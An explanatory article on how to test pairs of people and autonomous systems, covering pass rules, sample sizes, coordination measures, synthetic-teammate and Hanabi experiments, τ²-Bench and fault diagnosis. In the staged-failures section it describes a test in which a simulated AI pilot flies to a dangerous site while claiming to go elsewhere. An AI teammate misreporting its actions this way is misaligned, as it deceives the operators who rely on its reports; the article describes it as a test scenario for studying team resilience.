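A new model, display or training course changes the pair being tested. Developers can rerun the machine's own tests overnight after every change, but trials with people are too slow and expensive to repeat that often. The buyer and supplier should agree beforehand which changes require a new trial. For the wingman, these might include any change to how it chooses routes or when it alerts the pilot.

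Sparrow and colleagues expect this kind of retesting to continue as long as a system is in service, although they think spot checks may be enough. A spot check should include people who still have habits from the old version. Some scenarios should be new, since the old ones can't expose faults in functions the machine didn't have before.

### What official guidance asks for

Section 4.2.8 of the Department of Defense guidebook, one of its two sections on human-autonomy teams, lists the difficulties of testing them. It says that questionnaires about users' opinions aren't enough, and that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex, changing environment. It adds that current methods rely on single-use test cases, which don't account for people and machines working as partners.

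Section 5.4.3 recommends what to do about these problems:

- Write testable rules for who has authority and how control passes from one party to the other.
- Measure how well both the person and the machine perceive the situation, understand it and foresee what comes next.
- Check whether each party shares necessary information in time and makes its intentions clear.
- Test under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue.
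- Judge the results by their contribution to the mission.

The section also adapts the test to the person's role. If the machine needs her decision, testers should focus on whether the display helps her make an informed one. If she supervises, they should check that the machine detects anomalies and alerts her, and that she responds effectively. If it acts without her, they should check that it stays within the intent she gave it. The person in a tightly coupled pair may switch between these roles within a minute, so the test must also cover the switches.

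These are sensible recommendations, but neither section gives a sample size or a pass mark, or sets out a comparison with the person alone and the machine alone. The guidebook isn't a directive, and its summary describes the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". A test team can use it to check a plan for obvious gaps, but will have to choose and justify its own measures.

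The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2024), had earlier divided the work into four frameworks, for the AI model, human-systems integration, the integration of the whole system, and operational testing. Hobbs and colleagues organise their tests by how closely they resemble real flight. CDAO's division makes the person harder to forget, because human-systems integration has its own framework, but a project could hand that framework to a separate team and involve operators only after the main design decisions. The spacecraft stages show what has to work before the next, more expensive test, but a machine can go through them without being tested with an operator, as the satellite apparently did. A project could combine the two approaches by including operators at every stage from the first simulator onwards.

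The manual on operational testing is firmer than the guidebook, requiring testers to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team as well as with the rest of the system. But the version issued in December 2024 didn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them were not mature enough. That excludes controllers like the satellite's, which was trained by reinforcement learning, and agents built on language models.

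### How many operators to recruit

Trials by the same operator resemble each other. A pilot who misunderstands the wingman's display will probably misunderstand it in most of her missions, so her twentieth mission adds less information than another pilot's first. Testers can allow for this by calculating the number of effective trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would give equally precise results:

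effective trials = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of operators, *m* is the number of trials each one does, and *ρ* is the correlation between one operator's trials. For a success rate *p*, the 95 per cent margin of error is then about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / effective trials)

In an invented example, the pair succeeds in 80 per cent of trials and the correlation is 0.1. This means that operators' underlying success rates typically differ from the average by about 13 points. Two trials of the same total size give quite different precision:

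| | 12 operators, 20 trials each | 48 operators, 5 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Total trials | 240 | 240 |
| Effective trials | 240 / 2.9 ≈ 83 | 240 / 1.4 ≈ 171 |
| Margin of error | 8.6 points | 6.0 points |

Treating all 240 trials as independent would give a margin of 5.1 points in both cases. The 8.6-point margin is slightly too small, because 12 people are too few to show reliably how much operators differ. A standard correction for small samples raises it to about 9.7.

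More trials with the same people can't close the gap. As the number of trials per operator grows, the number of effective trials approaches *k*/*ρ*, which is 120 for 12 operators, so the margin would stay above 7 points however many missions they flew. After each operator has done a handful of trials, the money is usually better spent on recruiting and training another operator. New operators also bring fresh reactions to the perturbation tests.

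The right balance depends on the correlation, which testers can estimate from a small pilot study. If the correlation were 0.3, the 12 operators would provide only about 36 effective trials, and the 48 operators would provide about 109.

### A pass rule that can fail

A rule such as "the trial shall demonstrate effective teaming" can't fail, because almost any result demonstrates something. A useful rule names the results that would lead the buyer to reject the machine, and both sides agree to it before the first mission. For the wingman, 48 pilots could each fly five ordinary missions, one with a lost link and one with a false radar signal. The wingman would pass only if it met all three of these conditions, which are again invented:

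1. The pair completes at least 195 of the 240 ordinary missions. Abandoned missions count as failures.
2. At least 40 of the 48 pilots reject the route that the wingman proposes because of the false signal, before it turns.
3. No mission of any kind ends in a collision or needs a safeguard to prevent one.

The figure of 195 comes from the wingman's solo score of 75 per cent, which testers can measure very precisely by running the same kind of mission thousands of times in simulation. The pair passes only if the lower end of its 95 per cent range is above that score. The lower end is just above 75 per cent with 195 successes (81 per cent) but just below it with 192 (80 per cent), so a pair with 192 successes fails despite scoring five points higher than the wingman.

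This is strict but reasonable. If the pair's true success rate were 85 per cent, it would meet the first condition about nine times in ten. With 12 pilots flying 20 missions each, the pair would need 200 successes to give the same assurance, and would reach that number only about two times in three. A supplier with a good machine therefore has its own reason to pay for more pilots.

The second condition allows eight of the 48 pilots to miss the error. Even if 40 pilots catch it, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70 per cent, so a buyer who needs a higher rate should require more than 40 successes. The third condition is necessary but weak, because even if all 48 pilots got through a lost link without a collision, the true collision rate in such cases could be as high as 6 per cent. Stronger evidence about rare disasters has to come from simulation and hazard analysis.

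If the pair completes only 192 missions, the supplier can't add missions to the trial to improve the result. It can change the design and run a new trial with new scenarios, or the buyer can ask whether the wingman should do more of the job alone.

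## Measuring coordination and finding which side failed

After a failed trial, the buyer and supplier need to know what to change. They may need to know after a success too, because a good mission score can hide how much a person is making up for the machine. Suppose two pilots each bring home nine photographs out of ten, but one corrects her wingman's route twice and the other does so 30 times. The second pilot has little attention to spare for a busy radio or another wingman.

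Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, warn that mission outcomes alone won't reveal weaknesses of this kind. They want evaluators to measure how people and machines work together, as well as what each can do and what they achieve. They also recommend matching measures for person and machine, so that a test that records what a pilot was paying attention to, for example, also records what information the machine was processing.

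### Six measures from one log

Here is an invented log of a pilot and her wingman, in minutes and seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The wingman displays a route to the north and the reason, a radar to the south |
| 0:06 | The pilot accepts the route |
| 0:40 | The pilot tells the wingman that she will pass west of a cloud |
| 1:10 | The pilot asks how much fuel the wingman has |
| 1:13 | The wingman answers |
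| 2:00 | Testers cut the radio link |
| 2:20 | The link returns |
| 2:24 | The wingman displays a turn to the east |
| 2:31 | The pilot rejects the turn |
| 2:32 | The wingman cancels it |
| 2:45 | Both aircraft are back on the agreed route |

Testers can take four measures straight from this log, but workload and prediction need extra data:

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
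| Information offered unasked | 3 of 4 items | Useless information counts too |
| Response lag | Pilot 6 and 7 seconds, wingman 3 and 1 | A fast response may be a careless one |
| Corrections | 1, by the pilot | A low count may mean that nobody noticed the mistakes |
| Recovery time | 45 seconds from losing the link, or 25 from its return | The result depends on when the clock starts |
| Workload | Needs a questionnaire or a second task | It can fall because the person has given up |
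| Accuracy of predictions | Needs questions to the pilot and the wingman's own forecasts | Prediction is easy when nothing changes |

A single recovery time also may not show where the delay occurred. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* tracks three layers (communication, controls and the vehicle) as a team reorganises after a technology failure. A pilot and wingman might agree on a new plan within seconds but take much longer to carry it out.

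To measure prediction, testers can pause a simulation and ask the pilot what the wingman will do next. They can compare the wingman's forecasts with what she then does. If the forecasts are probabilities, a simple measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the wingman gave a 90 per cent probability that the pilot would accept the turn to the east. She rejected it, so that forecast scores 0.81. A more cautious forecast of 60 per cent would have scored 0.36. Lower is better, and a wingman that always forecast 50 per cent would score 0.25, so a higher average means its model of the pilot is worse than no model at all.

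### A synthetic pilot joins two people

The best-known experiments on coordination of this kind put a machine into a three-person crew. In a simulator in Arizona, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly an uncrewed aircraft and communicate by text chat. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint, the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

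Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a coordination score for this sequence:

(*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Here *I* is the time when the navigator gives the information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer gives feedback. If the information arrives 120 seconds before the feedback and the negotiation happens 40 seconds before the feedback, the score is 3. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the information. The score doesn't measure speed, because intervals of 12 and 4 seconds also give 3.

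In an early experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was human, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The participants who were told this made more suggestions to the pilot, reported less workload by the last mission and liked the pilot more, but their teams planned less and dealt with targets less efficiently. Beliefs about a partner can therefore change coordination even when the partner's abilities are the same. The deception may not have fully worked, since 90 per cent of the deceived participants later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question was leading.

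The main experiment had 30 teams, ten for each of three kinds of pilot, and each team was due to fly five missions of up to 40 minutes. The synthetic pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The control teams had an inexperienced human pilot. The remaining teams had a trained experimenter as pilot, who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right time.

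| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced person | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic pilot did its own job worse than an inexperienced person, yet its teams' mission scores were not statistically different from the control teams' scores. The two people on each team may have compensated for it, though the experiment didn't measure this directly. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), a journal article, reports the same main finding. A buyer who saw only the mission score might conclude that the program could replace a novice pilot.

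The messages help explain the difference in efficiency. Teams with the synthetic pilot volunteered the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, which Cooke and colleagues describe as more "pulling" of information than "pushing". In the human teams, questions about what others were doing became less frequent over the missions (from 14.2 to 7.4 in the control teams), probably because members learned what their partners would need. In the synthetic teams they stayed at about 5.5. The synthetic teams asked fewer of these questions than the others, so a low number isn't good evidence that people already have the information they need.

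In four of the synthetic teams' 50 missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates, and the researchers filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but a buyer would count a pilot that stops responding as a failure. If those four missions had scored zero, the synthetic teams' average would have been roughly 270 instead of 293, still slightly above the control teams' average.

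Teams with the trained experimenter as pilot did far better than the other teams, even though their navigators and photographers were equally inexperienced. Most of the room for improvement therefore seems to have been in how the pilot exchanged information, although the experimenter also flew better.

### Staged failures

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, compare these results with a third experiment, in which 20 teams faced deliberate failures. A trained experimenter played a synthetic pilot with a limited vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart, and met three kinds of trouble:

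- In an automation failure, information disappeared from the pilot's or photographer's display.
- In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed.
- In a cyber-attack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew to a dangerous site while claiming to be going somewhere else.

Over the missions, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they handled the cyber-attack badly. A plausible explanation is that a blank display is easy to notice, while a pilot that has misunderstood may keep sending normal-looking messages. But the attack also came in the busiest mission, so workload may have contributed. In one team that did badly, the navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure.

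The researchers also measured how regularly each team's pattern of messages repeated itself, from 0 per cent (never) to 100 per cent (perfectly). In the main experiment, teams with a synthetic pilot were rigid (52 per cent in an example team), control teams were unstable (34 per cent in an example team), and the successful teams with the trained experimenter fell in between (47 per cent in an example team). It makes sense that a crew needs both routine and flexibility, but this measure, though useful for research, is not ready to be a pass mark. The gap between 47 and 52 is small, and in the third experiment the paper calls a successful team "more rigid" than a poor one, although the successful team has the lower figure (48 per cent against 54).

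The ACT-R pilot struggled with ordinary chat, so the researchers gave its teammates message templates, which a current language model wouldn't need. But understanding a message is different from knowing when a partner needs one. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, attributes the poor shared awareness of human-autonomy teams partly to agents' failure to anticipate, but it relies on earlier experiments and doesn't settle whether newer agents do better.

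### Score and preference in Hanabi

A machine can also score well with people who would rather not work with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested this with a cooperative card game in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. They must work out why their partner gave a particular hint, and together they can score up to 25 points.

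The 29 participants each played three games with SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, and three with Other-Play, which learned the game and was designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers didn't tell them which was which. Scores didn't differ significantly, but players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. One player scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

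Novices rated the two partners about equally, while the 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. They knew what a hint normally means, and Other-Play often ignored that meaning. One player complained that it threw away the information he gave it. Some players reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had stopped trying to cooperate. A tester who saw only the workload ratings might have mistaken this for a good result.

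The study shows that testers need to measure performance and preference separately, but it had too few players to show that the two partners were equally effective. A follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures, such as how varied the AI's actions were. Testers who want a standard questionnaire can now use one from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which drew on 409 participants in three studies, 94 of whom played Hanabi.

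Preference matters most where people can choose whether to use the machine. Experts are often the first users of a new system, and if they stop cooperating with it, its trial score will be a poor predictor of its performance in service.

### Language-model agents and users who both act

Most early tests of language-model agents let only the agent act, while a simulated user supplied information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives both the agent and the simulated user tools. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent can look up a customer's account and change it, but only the user can operate the phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to work that out and get the user to switch airplane mode off. A program then checks whether the phone works.

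In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of these tasks, o4-mini 42 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. Leading models now solve nearly all of them. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists 99.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.4, and Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists 99.1 per cent for both GLM-5.2 and JT-35B-Flash. Buyers can therefore no longer use the test to determine which of the best agents cooperates best.

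Its method of finding faults is still useful, because a tester who removes one source of difficulty at a time can see how much each contributes. Barres and colleagues reran the tasks with the agent controlling the phone as well, so that it didn't need the user. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better and o4-mini did 25 points better, which estimates how much the agents lost by having to work through the user. In another version, the agent was given the correct sequence of actions and only had to get the user to carry them out.

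However, the simulated user may have caused some of the loss. Annotators checked 50 telephone-support conversations and found that the user had made mistakes in eight, including three where the mistakes were serious enough to prevent success. If such serious mistakes occurred in 6 per cent of all tasks, no agent could score 99 per cent. Either the simulated user has improved since, newer agents steer it away from such mistakes, or the small sample overstated the problem.

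### How well simulated users match people

The annotators judged whether the simulated user followed its instructions, used its tools properly and sounded natural. A simulated user could meet these criteria and still not behave like a real customer, who may misread the screen, say that she has restarted the phone when she hasn't, or hang up. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully capture the gap between an expert and a novice, though agents tended to do worse with a simulated user who knew little about technology. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) extends the test to voice and to users with different levels of expertise.

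*Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 study by Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated users with people in four countries on a related set of shopping tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They also stood in for some groups of speakers less well than others, so a product could do well in simulation but work badly for part of its market.

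The synthetic pilot scored 889 over 120 practice runs with simple software teammates, better than the average human pilot, but 608 with human teammates.

Simulated users are still useful for inexpensive tests, such as disturbing an agent in thousands of ways. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* measures how well agents maintain their accuracy when tools fail, data structures change or prompts are reworded. One agent has a robustness of 0.98 but an accuracy of only 44.6 per cent, so it performs poorly with or without disturbances. A measure of recovery should therefore always be reported with the agent's undisturbed score.

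Before relying on a simulated user, testers should have some real people do the same tasks and compare more than success rates. If people correct the agent twice as often as the simulated user does, the simulation will understate the work the agent creates.

### Longer work and what each party adds

Support calls are short and have a definite answer. *Collaborative Gym*, a framework Shao and colleagues published in 2025, covers longer jobs: planning a trip, analysing tables of data and writing a review of related research. The person and the agent can both work on the result and message each other at any time. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat fully autonomous ones in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for research reviews. Collaboration may have helped most with travel planning because users know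 what they want from a holiday better than an agent can. Developers have since replaced the models these agents used, and a stronger autonomous agent might narrow the gap.

Neither a win rate nor an average score separates the person's own skill from skill at working with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann tried to do this in their 2025 paper *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form,

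log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

with one ability for a person working alone and another for the same person working with an AI.

Measuring gains in odds makes them comparable between people. Suppose an AI triples the odds that each of two people answers correctly. Someone who was right 50 per cent of the time rises to 75 per cent, a gain of 25 points. Someone who was right 80 per cent of the time rises to 92 per cent, a gain of 12 points. Comparing percentages would make the weaker person seem much better at using the AI, although both gained equally in this model.

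Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to data from 667 people and found that the ability to work with an AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better with the AI but no better alone. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with how much a person took its perspective into account at that moment. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that training people in perspective-taking would help, but testers still have a reason not to choose operators by solo scores alone. The method needs many people and many questions with known answers, so it is easier to apply to a chatbot than to a wingman.

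### Locating the fault

Once the measures show that something went wrong, an investigator has to find out where. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection of an action. Their example is a radar that alerts an operator to threats. If the operator keeps missing one kind of threat, there are at least five possible explanations. The radar may not detect the threat. The software may classify it wrongly, determine that no alert is needed, or choose an ineffective kind of alert. Or the alert may work as intended, but the operator doesn't notice it.

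The person's decisions have the same stages, and the exchange between the parties can fail as well:

| Stage | Machine's record | Person's record | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor data and the objects it identified | What the screen showed and where she looked | Somebody missed or misidentified something |
| Reasoning | Its predictions and their probabilities | Her answers when testers pause the trial | The facts were right but the conclusion was wrong |
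| Choice of action | The options it considered and how it ranked them | Her command and her reason for it | The conclusion was right but the action didn't suit the goal |
| Exchange | Messages sent, received and displayed | What she said, heard and took it to mean | Each action made sense alone, but the two didn't fit together |

To tell poor perception from poor reasoning, an investigator needs not only records of the machine's outputs but also the raw sensor data and every change the data made to the machine's world model, the store of information from which it makes decisions. Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish a world model that is incorrect from one that is incomplete. A car might have the right figure for its wheels' grip and still brake badly on ice because its designers left out the temperature, a fault that better software for reading the existing sensors wouldn't fix.

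The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 shows how internal records can help explain a failure. Writing soon after the crash, Sparrow and colleagues could only list possibilities, among them that the car had misidentified the pedestrian, misjudged where she was going, or left the response to the driver. The accident investigators' final report in 2019 drew on the car's data, which showed that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. With each change, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. When it finally recognised the danger, it waited a second before responding, a delay its designers had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Video showed that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. There were faults in perception, reasoning and choice of action, involving both the car and the driver,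 and correcting only one of them might not have been enough.

Engineers can't fully fix every fault. A radar that often misses fast-moving targets probably has a defect they can repair. But a more sensitive setting that catches more slow-moving targets will also produce more false alarms, so someone has to choose between missed targets and false alarms. Some stationary targets may be indistinguishable from their background on that radar, so the team has to work around the limitation.

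For an agent built on a language model, the useful record includes the exact instructions and documents the model had received at each step, its tool calls and their results, the model version, and any edits the user made in the meantime. Sierra, the company behind τ²-Bench, offers a viewer that lets developers see the interactions that produced a score.

Records of the person and the machine have to use the same clock, because a two-second error can make a response look like a cause. To find out what the person understood, testers can question her right after the event while showing her a replay. The replay stops before the outcome because people who know how an event ended tend to remember having expected it.

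### One failed handover

Imagine that a car is driving itself on a motorway and comes to a closed lane. It asks the driver to take over, she puts her hands on the wheel, and 11 seconds later the car hits the cones. The two records, again invented, show this:

| Time | Car's record | Driver's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Identifies cones ahead | Looking at her phone |
| 0.3 s | Predicts that it will reach them in 14 seconds | Looking at her phone |
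| 0.5 s | Displays "Hold the wheel" and sounds a tone | Looks up a second later |
| 3.0 s | Detects her hands and stops steering | Holds the wheel and looks at the dashboard |
| 3.1 s | Records "driver in control" | Looks at the road from 5 seconds on, but doesn't steer |
| 14.3 s | Records a collision | Says later that she expected the car to change lanes |

The car correctly perceived the cones and predicted when it would reach them. Asking for help was sensible and left her enough time, since she was holding the wheel within three seconds. She had seen both the message and the cones, so her perception wasn't at fault either.

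Her conclusion was wrong but understandable, because in many cars with steering assistance, drivers get a message to hold the wheel while the car continues to steer. The car treated her hands on the wheel as acceptance of control, but she thought the message meant she should be ready, so the main fault was in the communication between them. The car's world model was also incomplete because it recorded where her hands were but not whether she knew she was steering.

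An investigator with only the car's record would probably have blamed an inattentive driver and recommended a stricter driver monitor. A stricter monitor wouldn't have helped, because she was watching the road for the last nine seconds.

The diagnosis is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Testers can put new drivers through the same scene in a simulator and change only the message, to "Steer now". If far fewer drivers hit the cones, the wording was a large part of the problem. The testers can then restore the old message and have the car keep steering until the driver turns the wheel. If even fewer drivers hit the cones, the supplier should change how the car hands over control, because that also protects drivers who misread the message.

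### Pilots in crewed and uncrewed flights

Air forces have begun to fly pairs like those in the wingman examples. In June 2025 the U.S. Air Force announced that the crews of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat exercise. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger drone over Nevada. That December, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat worked with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft in Australia and destroyed a target drone with a missile.

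These flights showed that the radio links, software and cockpit controls can work in the air. The public announcements gave no figures for the pilots' workload, how quickly they responded, how often they had to correct the drones or how well they predicted the drones' behavior. An F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to divert attention from flying and fighting to use the tablet. A successful flight doesn't show how much attention the drone required.

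*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) lists what the pilot and the autonomous system need to know about each other, from the system's current mode to the pilot's remaining capacity. The paper reports no flight trial, but testers could turn most of its list into questions to ask during a paused simulation. Live flights can't be paused, so testers could start with synchronized drone logs and cockpit recordings, and count how often the pilot had to step in.
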